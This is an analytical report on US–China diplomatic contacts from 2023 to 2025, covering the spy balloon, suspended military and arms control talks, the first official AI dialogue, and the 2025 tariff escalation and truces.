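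China said westerly winds had blown a civilian research airship with "limited self-steering capability" off course. The Pentagon called this false and said the balloon had deliberately crossed the United States to watch military sites.

American officials later accepted part of the Chinese account. They said they had tracked the balloon from its launch on Hainan island, that it had probably been heading for Guam and Hawaii, and that strong winds had blown it off course. On 9 February Biden said he did not think China's leaders had known where it was.

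US officials also changed their account of what data the balloon had collected and transmitted. At first they said it had transmitted nothing to China, but did not say whether it had collected anything (Military Times, 2023). In April unnamed officials told NBC that it had gathered electronic signals from military bases and sent them to China, which the Pentagon could not confirm. On 29 June the Pentagon's press secretary, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said the balloon "did not collect while it was transiting the United States". He added that it was capable of collecting intelligence and that American forces had taken steps to limit this. According to Good Morning America, the Pentagon's position was that the balloon had neither collected nor transmitted data.

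The most likely explanation is that China lost control of a real surveillance balloon. But Blinken had to decide whether to postpone his trip almost five months before Ryder's statement, and he had already made the trip by the time Ryder spoke.

### Why Blinken stayed at home

In February 2023 Washington acted first, but more gently than Beijing had in August 2022, when it cut the channels and Washington objected. Blinken postponed his trip rather than cancelling it, telling Wang Yi, by then China's top foreign policy official, that he would visit "as soon as conditions allow". By 14 February he had set a condition, telling NPR that he would go when "China demonstrates that it wants to engage in a responsible manner" (Michigan Public, 2023). The condition was vague enough for Blinken to decide when China had met it.

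Domestic politics shaped the decision to postpone the trip. The White House had wanted to keep the balloon quiet so the trip could go ahead, but the photographs from Montana made that impossible. On the day Blinken was due to leave, the balloon was over Missouri and Republicans were asking why Biden had not shot it down. A senior State Department official acknowledged China's statement of regret but said the department had made its decision after consulting other agencies and Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Blinken postpones Beijing trip following Chinese spy balloon controversy* (2023). On 9 February the House of Representatives voted 419–0 to condemn China.

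The earlier balloons also suggest that publicity mattered. Officials said Chinese balloons had briefly crossed the continental United States at least three times during Trump's first term. The public did not know about those flights, and no secretary of state cancelled a trip over them. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 balloon stayed much longer, but Blinken would very likely have made his trip if nobody in Billings had seen it.

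American domestic politics twice disrupted diplomacy that the White House wanted to continue. In 2022 Biden could not stop a member of Congress from making a trip, and China punished his administration for it. Six months later, pressure from Congress made it harder for his secretary of state to travel.

Beijing at first took the postponement calmly. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that "neither side has ever announced that there would be a visit" and that it respected the American announcement. This position was convenient because it let Beijing avoid treating the postponement as a snub. Wang told Blinken by telephone on 3 February that both sides should "communicate in time, avoid misjudgment and manage differences", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023).

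Susan Shirk, a China scholar and former American diplomat, predicted that day that Beijing would keep its response low-key and try to reschedule the trip quickly, Michigan Public reported. The shootdown, which China called an excessive use of force, probably prevented that, and Blinken did not reach Beijing for another four and a half months.

Blinken and Wang met at a security conference in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson on the China-US Engagement* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described the meeting as "informal contact" that the Americans had requested, and said Wang had accused Washington of abusing force. According to the American account reported by DW, Blinken said such an intrusion must never happen again and warned China against giving Russia material support. Neither man seems to have changed his position, but they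 were at least talking, while the two countries' defence chiefs were not.

### The call that Wei refused

The Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei immediately after the shootdown. Austin used a special crisis line, hoping to explain quickly what had happened and ease tensions, AP reported. China refused, and the Pentagon said so publicly on 7 February. Two days later China's defence ministry confirmed the refusal, saying the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue and exchanges", according to The Washington Times (2023).

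Because the ministry did not explain its refusal right away, the refusal at first looked like a missed call. Once the ministry stated its grievance, the refusal looked more like a very short suspension, although China did not announce that it was closing the line. A bad atmosphere is an odd reason to refuse a crisis call, because governments set up crisis lines for such moments.

However, the refusal did little immediate harm. The balloon was already in the sea, nobody was hurt, and the Pentagon itself said it had posed no physical threat. China could therefore decline to talk at little risk, which fits Yun Sun's argument that Beijing withheld military contact because it thought war was unlikely. The incident does not show whether Wei would also have refused to talk if two warships had just collided.

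### Li Shangfu and the refused meeting in Singapore

In March 2023 General Li Shangfu, still under the American sanctions of 2018 over Russian weapons, replaced Wei.

In May the Pentagon proposed that Austin and Li meet at the yearly security conference in Singapore at the start of June, but China declined. The two men shook hands at the opening dinner but had no substantial conversation. The Americans argued that the sanctions did not prevent Li from meeting Austin. China wanted them lifted and treated them as a sign that Washington was not sincere about talking. Biden said in May that the matter was under negotiation, but the State Department then said it had no plans to lift the sanctions.

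It would have been awkward for Li to meet as an equal with a representative of the government that had sanctioned him. But Beijing knew about the sanctions when it made him minister, and it had rescheduled the joint staff talks for 2019 despite them. The sanctions therefore look like a useful reason for the refusal, but not the only one. The Pentagon's problem became more urgent on 3 June, during the conference, when a Chinese destroyer crossed about 150 yards in front of the USS *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait.

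Neither government gave way over Li. He disappeared from public view at the end of August, and China dismissed him on 24 October, three weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. China later expelled him from the Communist Party for corruption. His removal in a purge of the Chinese military cleared an obstacle that had blocked top-level military talks for months, because his successor, Dong Jun, was not under American sanctions. In April 2024 Austin and Dong held the first talks between the two countries' defence chiefs since November 2022.

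### From Vienna to Woodside

Relations began to recover slowly. In early April Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as Speaker, in California, and China held three days of exercises around Taiwan. A month later, on 10 and 11 May, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi in Vienna for more than eight hours. A senior American official later said the channel between the two men had been important for "difficult, low-profile conversations", according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The two governments announced the Vienna meeting only after it had taken place, so public anger could not stop it, an advantage Blinken's February trip had lacked.

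Visits followed through the summer:

- **18–19 June:** Blinken made his postponed trip and met Xi. Neither side had expected any substantive improvement, AFP's *With Blinken trip, US and China seek stability but no breakthroughs* (2023) reported beforehand. Blinken repeatedly asked for military channels to reopen, and China did not agree.
- **6–9 July:** Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen visited Beijing.
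- **13 July:** Blinken and Wang met again on the sidelines of talks in Jakarta, where Wang urged Washington to "work with China", according to AFP's *Wang tells Blinken to 'work with China' on improving US ties* (2023).
- **16–19 July:** John Kerry held climate talks in Beijing.
- **27–30 August:** Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing and Shanghai. She and her Chinese counterpart set up a working group on commercial disputes and a separate exchange of information on how Washington enforces its export controls.

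On 23 August, four days before Raimondo arrived, the State Department approved a $500 million sale of infrared sensors for Taiwan's F-16s. China protested but still received her. It might have responded differently to a much larger sale.

Beijing was willing to talk about trade, finance and climate well before it would restore the military channels. It probably held those back for the summit because Biden wanted them most. Xi also had reasons to want a good summit. The Chinese economy was struggling as he prepared to go to San Francisco for a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. End and Kemp (2023) reported that he planned to dine with American executives and was expected to press Biden to relax trade curbs. Wang Yi went to Washington at the end of October to prepare for the visit.

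### What Woodside restored and created

Biden and Xi met on 15 November at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They had not spoken since Bali, according to Semafor's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*. They agreed to reopen or create six channels.

| Channel | Before Woodside | First contact afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Senior military contact** | China had refused calls and meetings with Austin since the balloon | Video call between the two countries' top officers, 21 December 2023 |
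| **Defense Policy Coordination Talks** | Cancelled in August 2022 | 8–9 January 2024, Washington |
| **Counternarcotics working group** | New, but cooperation suspended since August 2022 | 30 January 2024, Beijing |
| **Maritime safety talks** | Cancelled in August 2022 | 3–4 April 2024, Honolulu |
| **Official AI talks** | New | 14 May 2024, Geneva |
| **Theatre commanders' calls** | Cancelled in August 2022, hardly used before that | September 2024, by video |

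The military talks took longer to restore than the announcement implied. The first call between theatre commanders came almost ten months after the summit. The White House said the two governments were "resuming" these calls, while the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes Reached* (2023) said only that they had agreed to "conduct" them, which was more accurate because the channel had hardly existed before. Wang also said the military channels would resume "on the basis of equality and respect", a phrase missing from the American version. If Beijing ever wanted to halt the talks again, it could claim that Washington had not met those terms.

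Neither government's list mentioned three of the August 2022 measures, on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance and cross-border crime. Some of this work resumed more quietly. The US homeland security secretary and China's minister of public security discussed law enforcement by video on 10 January 2024, according to the Institute for China-America Studies, and that summer a chartered American flight returned 116 migrants to China. The presidents also agreed to open consultations on extending the 1979 science agreement, which had stayed in force through the first trade war.

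The AI talks were the newest and vaguest item. The White House said their purpose was to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety, while Wang said only that the presidents had agreed to establish them. The Carnegie Endowment called this a modest result and noted that the talks' form and substance were both unclear. This vagueness may have made the talks easier to agree on, but officials still had to settle their purpose.

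### What each side gave

The clearest bargain was over drugs. On 16 November, the day after the summit, the Commerce Department took the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science off the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed organisations. Washington had added the institute in 2020 over alleged abuses against Uyghurs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) says that removing an organisation takes a unanimous vote of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, but gives no reason for the decision.

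State Department spokesman Matt Miller said the institute's listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and that removal was appropriate given the steps China was willing to take (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). China's drug control commission announced that Washington had also lifted its sanctions on the National Narcotics Laboratory (Yang, 2023, *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'*), but the American rule names only the institute.

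China moved at about the same time. American officials listed its actions in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Counternarcotics Working Group Trip to Beijing* (2024):

- It warned its chemical industry that it would enforce the law on trade in fentanyl ingredients.
- It shut down some suppliers, and international payment accounts were blocked, in what the officials called its first such enforcement since 2017.
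- It reported 145 incidents, such as suspicious shipments, to an international database, after almost three years without doing so.

The warning to industry met one of Washington's main requests but also served China's own purposes. A chemical exporter could read it as advice on avoiding arrest as much as on stopping the drug trade. The South China Morning Post reported that it listed 51 chemicals controlled in the United States and told companies to beware of "entrapment" by foreign police and of American claims to jurisdiction abroad.

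China had announced the suspension of drug cooperation as punishment for Pelosi's visit, but Washington got it restored without conceding anything on Taiwan. In exchange, Washington lifted the sanction on the institute, which China had complained about since 2020. This suggests that the sanction was the real obstacle, or at least that Beijing was willing to set aside Pelosi's visit for something it wanted more.

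The concession drew objections in Washington. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, told Ching that fentanyl was a grave problem but that the persecution of the Uyghurs also concerned both parties. Senator Blackburn's office published a letter accusing the administration of caring more about "giving the CCP a victory on the world stage". Critics could also argue that rewarding China for restoring help it had withdrawn might encourage Beijing to withdraw it again. Miller answered that the administration had to make "tough decisions" to get cooperation. Given how many Americans fentanyl was killing, the trade was defensible, but only if China kept acting after it had received the concession.

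China kept acting against synthetic drugs for at least a year after the summit. By November 2024, according to a White House briefing, it had put 55 synthetic drugs and ingredients under legal control, closed dozens of online platforms and shops, and arrested hundreds of people. In the month before the briefing, it had also moved to arrest two groups of people indicted in the United States. The administration, which was assessing its own policy, credited this cooperation with part of the fall in overdose deaths but did not estimate how much.

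It is harder to identify what China got in return for reopening the military channels. Washington did not lift the sanctions on Li or announce any limit on arms for Taiwan. End and Kemp reported that Xi told Biden to "stop arming Taiwan" and that Biden asked Xi to respect Taiwan's coming elections. Neither got a public commitment. Xi did get a cordial visit to California, and after fifteen months the suspension was no longer gaining him much. The Pentagon had kept sending ships and aircraft near China's coast while the talks were suspended.

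After the channels reopened, Washington and Beijing still disagreed about where American forces could operate. Washington said it would keep flying and sailing wherever international law allows, while Beijing claimed jurisdiction over nearly all of the sea and airspace near its coast. In the Carnegie Endowment's commentary on the summit, Isaac Kardon, who studies Chinese sea power, warned that these positions would make another incident like the EP-3 collision of 2001 "nearly impossible to deescalate". Sourabh Gupta, a specialist on US–China relations, was more impressed by the number of new working groups, which would let officials deal with irritants at short notice. But Gupta (2024) thought the summit had failed to turn the two countries away from "selective decoupling", the deliberate separation of their advanced industries.

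## 2024: the first official AI talks and the suspended arms control talks

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first official talks on artificial intelligence, which Biden and Xi had agreed to at Woodside six months earlier. Two months later, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments held no further round of either set of talks while Biden was president, although neither had suspended the AI talks.

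### The Geneva meeting

Tarun Chhabra, a White House official for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and from four government bodies that deal with science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

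Before the meeting, a senior American official compared it to Cold War talks with the Soviet Union on avoiding nuclear war, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Afterwards, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the Americans had stressed that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and had raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC". They did not specify the misuse. China said it wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI and had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. Those restrictions included export controls on advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but it produced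 no agreement.

Four people who attended later described a worse meeting to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

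Daniel Remler, a State Department official who took part, doubted that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed. He thought China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different path. If he was right, China was partly bargaining when it called the risks academic. But Remler and Sullivan both worked for Biden, and no Chinese participant has given a comparable account.

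Singer's explanation, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), is that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a meeting run by generalists on both sides, with technical expertise "sorely lacking". Neither account fully matches the delegation lists, since Chinese technology ministries attended and policy officials led the American team. Either way, Singer's main point holds that the two governments expected different conversations. Washington also rejected easing the chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety, so Chinese officials who had come mainly to get the controls eased had little reason to return quickly.

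### Why no second round followed

*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* noted that neither government indicated after Geneva whether or when they would meet again. When Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, the two sides agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentioned only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Sullivan told reporters the next day that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round".

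The Chinese ministry had promised both a second round of AI talks and a video call between military theatre commanders. The commanders spoke in September, but the AI officials did not meet again.

After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the AI talks. He recalled that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem very interested. According to Asia Society's analysis, neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of government. The talks lapsed without any announcement. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024) had warned that a Trump administration might suspend them, but no second round was pending when Trump took office. The two governments next held an official AI dialogue in September 2026, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called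 their first.

The talks could easily lapse because they had no schedule, so no official had to explain a missed date. But the lack of a schedule is a weak explanation on its own, since the four dialogues of 2017 lapsed despite a plan to meet every year.

The election explains more, but mainly from January 2025 onwards. Sullivan said in Beijing that Chinese officials recognised elections and transitions as "sensitive periods", and they may have preferred to wait for the next president. Yet the commanders held their call and the presidents reached an agreement on nuclear weapons during those months, so the election did not stop the two governments from taking up new business. In 2024, it is more likely that Beijing did not expect to get much from another round. Sullivan believed that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi sincerely wanted the channel but felt much less urgency than the Americans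 and expected the process to take a long time.

### What the arms control talks had achieved

The arms control talks began with one meeting in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit. Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state. These were the two governments' first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years, according to Marianas Variety's *US urges discussions with China on practical nuclear risk reduction steps*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) recorded that the officials covered nuclear security, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and security in space. Arms Control Today's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* reported that the presidents agreed at Woodside to continue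 working-level consultations on arms control.

The Americans made three proposals at the November meeting:

- The two countries would notify each other of missile launches.
- They would set up a crisis hotline.
- They would take steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space.

In January 2024 a White House official, Pranay Vaddi, was still waiting for China's response. On 15 May, the day after the Geneva AI meeting, the State Department's top arms control official, Bonnie Jenkins, told a Senate committee that China had given no "substantive response" and had declined a second meeting. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports her testimony.

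China had its own proposal, a treaty in which nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Jenkins said the US government would have to consider it internally. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Stewart said Washington was willing to discuss the idea but wanted to know how it fitted with China's nuclear buildup. The Pentagon expected China's arsenal to grow from 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030.

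After eight months, the talks had produced one meeting and no agreement. The Americans had wanted to learn about China's nuclear plans, and one senior official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. Kulacki (2024) describes both disappointments in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for arms control.

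### The suspension of 17 July

China announced the suspension at a routine press conference, after a reporter from China News Service, a state news agency, asked about American complaints that China had refused another round of talks. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said Washington had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests, which had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks. He said China would therefore "hold off" discussing a new round and that the United States was fully responsible. Lin added that China would still communicate about international arms control if Washington respected its "core interests" and created the necessary conditions (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). Five days earlier, the ministry had announced measures against six American military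 companies and five executives over the same sales.

*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four arms sales since the November meeting. Washington approved $300 million of military electronics and support in December 2023 and another $75 million in February. In June it approved $300 million of F-16 parts and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking a target. The four sales totaled just over $1 billion, about a sixth of the value of the package that led China to suspend military visits in 2010.

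The timing also weakens the official explanation. China had declined a second meeting by mid-May, before Washington approved the two June sales, which made up nearly two thirds of the total. The refusal was at least two months old when Lin publicly explained it. Taiwan could still have been part of the original reason, because in April Congress had provided $2 billion in military financing for the island through a programme that normally serves sovereign states.

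The same day, State Department spokesman Matthew Miller called the step "unfortunate" and said China had chosen "to follow Russia's lead" in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. He warned that this would make an arms race more likely. He said Washington remained open to practical measures to reduce risk but would keep strengthening the defences of its allies and partners (State Department, *Department Press Briefing*, 2024). He did not offer China anything on Taiwan in return for resuming the talks.

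Kulacki argues that Beijing suspended the talks over tariffs, technology restrictions and American military activity near China, as well as arms sales. After an unofficial meeting of nuclear experts in Shanghai in March 2024, one long-standing Chinese participant said that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Kulacki has no direct evidence that such opinions influenced the suspension of official talks, but he thinks it highly likely because the experts' views went to senior officials. The Chinese organisers sent 17 people to the meeting and insisted on a session for young scholars, which suggests that they still expected arms control talks to matter eventually.

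Beijing probably saw little value in the official arms control talks in the form Washington wanted, because they would have required China to reveal more about an arsenal it was rapidly expanding. China lost little by suspending them, as with the channels it cut in 2022.

### An agreement in Lima and a refusal in Laos

In late October 2024 Washington approved larger arms sales to Taiwan: radars worth up to $828 million and air defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion. Xi still met Biden in Lima, Peru, on 16 November. The two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

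Washington had already made this commitment on its own and had been urging China and Russia to match it. The day before the Geneva talks, an American spokesperson would not confirm that the subject would be a priority. According to a 2026 Asia Society analysis, the Lima statement was the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that they could agree on something about AI.

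Xi could accept the statement while the arms control talks were suspended because it committed China to much less. It set out a principle and did not require either military to give notice of a launch or answer a hotline. Xi could also present it as an agreement between presidents, without sending Sun back to the negotiations that the foreign ministry had halted over Taiwan.

Days later China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin at a conference of Asian defence officials in Laos. A senior American defence official said China had blamed the arms sales (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). The official doubted that this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had previously cited sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit.

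Each of those disputes was real, so the list does not show that the complaint about arms was insincere. Xi's meeting with Biden shortly before, despite the same sales, is stronger evidence that it was. But Beijing has often cut contact between defence officials while the presidents kept talking, and it gave up little by refusing to meet Austin in protest, since he had only two months left in office. The official did not know whether the refusal meant a wider pause. Biden had said in Lima that military leaders were talking regularly "at multiple levels".

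Dong's post is also largely ceremonial. In August, six weeks after China suspended the arms control talks, Sullivan had met General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of China's top military commission. Sullivan said it was the first such meeting by an American official in eight years (White House, *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China*, 2024).

### Why arms sales closed some channels and not others

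China objected to arms sales all year, but it treated its contacts with the United States very differently.

| Contact | What happened in 2024 | Did China blame arms sales? |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms control talks** | China suspended them on 17 July | Yes |
| **Defence ministers** | They met in Singapore on 31 May, but Dong refused to meet in Laos | Yes, for the refusal |
| **AI talks** | One round in May, then a lapse | No |
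| **Theatre commanders** | They held a video call in September | No halt |
| **Drugs, law enforcement, migrant returns, climate** | Both sides agreed in August to continue | No halt |
| **Presidents** | They met in Lima on 16 November | No halt |

Most of the cooperation that China had halted over Pelosi's visit and later resumed continued after the arms sales of 2024. The sales were a more routine provocation than a visit by the Speaker, and China had only recently restored those channels. Beijing was also preparing for a meeting with Biden. It protested by suspending arms control talks that were already making no progress and by declining one meeting with a departing defence secretary.

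The AI talks do not belong with those two cases. Six weeks after Lin's announcement, China agreed in principle to another AI round, which it would have been unlikely to do if it was withholding AI talks over Taiwan. A dispute over chip controls did hurt the talks, but those controls concern AI itself, so this was not issue linkage.

Beijing would reopen the arms control talks only if the United States respected China's "core interests", but the Biden administration was unwilling to stop arming Taiwan in exchange for a second meeting about a hotline. The AI talks could resume without any concession on Taiwan if both governments wanted to meet and agreed on a date.

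## 2025: tariffs, and the truces from Geneva to Busan

On 1 February 2025, twelve days after returning to office, President Donald Trump ordered a 10 percent tariff on all Chinese goods, saying Beijing had not done enough to keep fentanyl out of the United States. This was issue linkage, a trade penalty imposed over a complaint about drugs. By mid-April each government was taxing most of the other's goods at well over 100 percent. Five rounds of talks and a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping then produced a truce that nearly collapsed twice.

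### How the rates reached 145 and 125 percent

The American rate combined two tariffs. Trump doubled the fentanyl tariff to 20 percent on 3 March. On 2 April he announced a second, "reciprocal" tariff, which he justified by America's trade deficits. The rate would be at least 10 percent for most countries and 34 percent for China. The order let Trump raise the rate on any country that retaliated, and he raised China's twice in two days.

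The table follows Hammond and Burkhart (2026), in *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions*, a Congressional Research Service timeline, and the published orders.

| Announced | Step | US additional rate on China | Chinese rate on all US goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 February** | US fentanyl tariff of 10% | 10% | None |
| **3 March** | US adds 10 points over fentanyl | 20% | None |
| **2 April** | US reciprocal tariff of 34% | 54% | None |
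| **4 April** | China responds with 34% | 54% | 34% |
| **8 April** | US adds 50 points | 104% | 34% |
| **9 April** | China adds 50 points | 104% | 84% |
| **9 April** | US adds 41 points | 145% | 84% |
| **11 April** | China adds 41 points | 145% | 125% |

The American tariffs therefore totaled 145 percent, made up of 20 points imposed over fentanyl and 125 points of reciprocal tariff (34 + 50 + 41). China's 125 percent was the sum of the same three figures. It excluded the 10 to 15 percent tariffs that China had put on selected American goods, such as coal, natural gas and cars, in response to the fentanyl tariff.

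Trump cited Chinese retaliation as his reason for both April increases, in the Federal Register documents *Amendment to Reciprocal Tariffs and Updated Duties as Applied to Low-Value Imports* (2025) and *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (2025). The two governments moved so fast that China replaced its 34 percent rate with 84 percent before the original rate was due to take effect on 10 April.

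These figures also exclude tariffs remaining from the first trade war. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026) includes them and puts the April averages at about 164 percent on Chinese goods and 146 percent on American ones. But these averages do not account for exemptions, and on 11 April Trump exempted certain semiconductors and consumer electronics from the reciprocal tariff.

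China stopped raising its tariffs on American goods at 125 percent. Its finance ministry said that the Chinese market could no longer accept American goods at such rates and that China would not respond to further American increases, S&P Global (2025) reported. Beijing called the tariffs a "numbers game" that "will become a joke", according to RTHK's *China raises tariffs on US goods to 125pc* (2025). Raising a tariff that already blocks most trade does little further damage. China had also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American car, aerospace and defence companies need, and this gave it more leverage than another tariff increase would have.

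### Geneva, and what went wrong in three weeks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Geneva on 10–11 May. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side withdrew its last two tariff increases, totalling 91 points, suspended 24 of the original 34 points for 90 days, and kept the other 10. This cut of 115 points on each side lowered the American rate to 30 percent, because the 20 percent fentanyl tariff stayed in place, and the Chinese rate to 10 percent.

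China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The three negotiators would keep meeting, in either country or a third one, and working-level officials could meet when needed. This trade consultation mechanism continued through all the disputes of the following months.

Each side soon accused the other of undermining the Geneva agreement. On 30 May Greer accused China of "slow rolling their compliance", mainly on rare earths, Fortune (2025) reported. Trump wrote the same day that China had "totally violated" the agreement but did not specify how, according to the Deccan Herald. Three days later China blamed the United States for issuing new guidance on AI chips, stopping sales of chip-design software and planning to revoke Chinese students' visas, Bodeen (2025) reported. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said these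 actions had "seriously disrupted the Geneva consensus". The chip guidance included warnings about Huawei's AI chips, according to DW.

Washington had the stronger case based on the text. The joint statement required the United States only to cut tariffs and did not bar new export controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) had added that other American measures would remain. But a Chinese official could reasonably question the value of a truce if Washington could add restrictions a few days later. The negotiators had settled the tariffs in detail but barely addressed export controls, the harder subject.

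### London and Stockholm

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and negotiators meeting in London on 9 and 10 June agreed on a framework for carrying out the Geneva terms. China would approve exports of rare earths, and Washington would lift the restrictions it had added since Geneva, including those on chip-design software. Trump also said that Chinese students could continue to attend American universities. Washington had thus threatened an educational exchange and then used it as a concession in a dispute about minerals and chips, linking separate issues as it had with the fentanyl tariff.

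The two governments never published a joint text of the London terms, and they left a dispute over shipping unresolved. In April Washington had announced fees on Chinese vessels using American ports, to begin on 14 October. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, later said that after London it had replied in writing to the American accusations about China's shipbuilding industry and suggested ways to cooperate, but that Washington had shown a "negative attitude".

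The Stockholm round on 28 and 29 July mostly extended the truce. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025), each side agreed to keep 24 percentage points of its tariffs suspended for another 90 days from 12 August. MOFCOM (2025) described this understanding on 31 July, but Trump did not sign the extension until 11 August, the day before it was due to start. China again promised to carry out its Geneva commitments on non-tariff measures. The statement still contained no American promise about export controls.

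### Madrid and the Affiliates Rule

On 14 and 15 September, the negotiators met in Madrid and reached a framework agreement on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which faced a US ban unless its owner sold the American business. Two weeks later, Washington issued a rule that nearly ended the truce.

The Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, had restricted sales only to the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, with their stakes added together. A firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another was now covered. Exporters also had to investigate further if a listed organisation held a significant minority stake. Most of the changes took effect at once, and the Bureau of Industry and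 Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) presented them as closing a loophole.

The exact number of companies the rule reached was unknown. MOFCOM said it affected thousands of Chinese companies, while Caixin (2025), a Chinese business news outlet, gave the number as 20,000 in a headline. By either count, one announcement restricted far more companies than Washington could have added by naming them individually.

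The Commerce Department's argument is sound on enforcement grounds, because a list that a buyer can avoid by setting up a subsidiary does not restrict very much, but the timing was the problem. MOFCOM complained that in the 20 days after Madrid, Washington had issued the rule, blacklisted more Chinese organisations and pressed ahead with the port fees, and that this had "undermined the atmosphere" of the talks. Chinese spokesmen had used similar words about the balloon in 2023 and arms sales in 2024 to explain why China would not talk, but this time the ministry asked Washington to continue using the trade mechanism.

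On 9 October China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths and related items. MOFCOM called them a normal improvement to its export control system and said they would help to protect world peace, since armies use these metals. It did not call them retaliation for the Affiliates Rule, but it cited the rule when defending itself. Three weeks later China agreed to suspend its controls at the same time as Washington suspended the rule. The simultaneous suspensions make China's explanation look weaker, along with the American claim that the rule was purely a matter of national security.

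### The 100 percent threat

On 10 October Trump threatened export controls on all critical software and a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, which would have raised the additional rate from 30 to 130 percent. He also suggested calling off a planned meeting with Xi, according to MNI's *MOFCOM Touts 'Stable Supply Chains' After US Affiliate Rule Suspension*.

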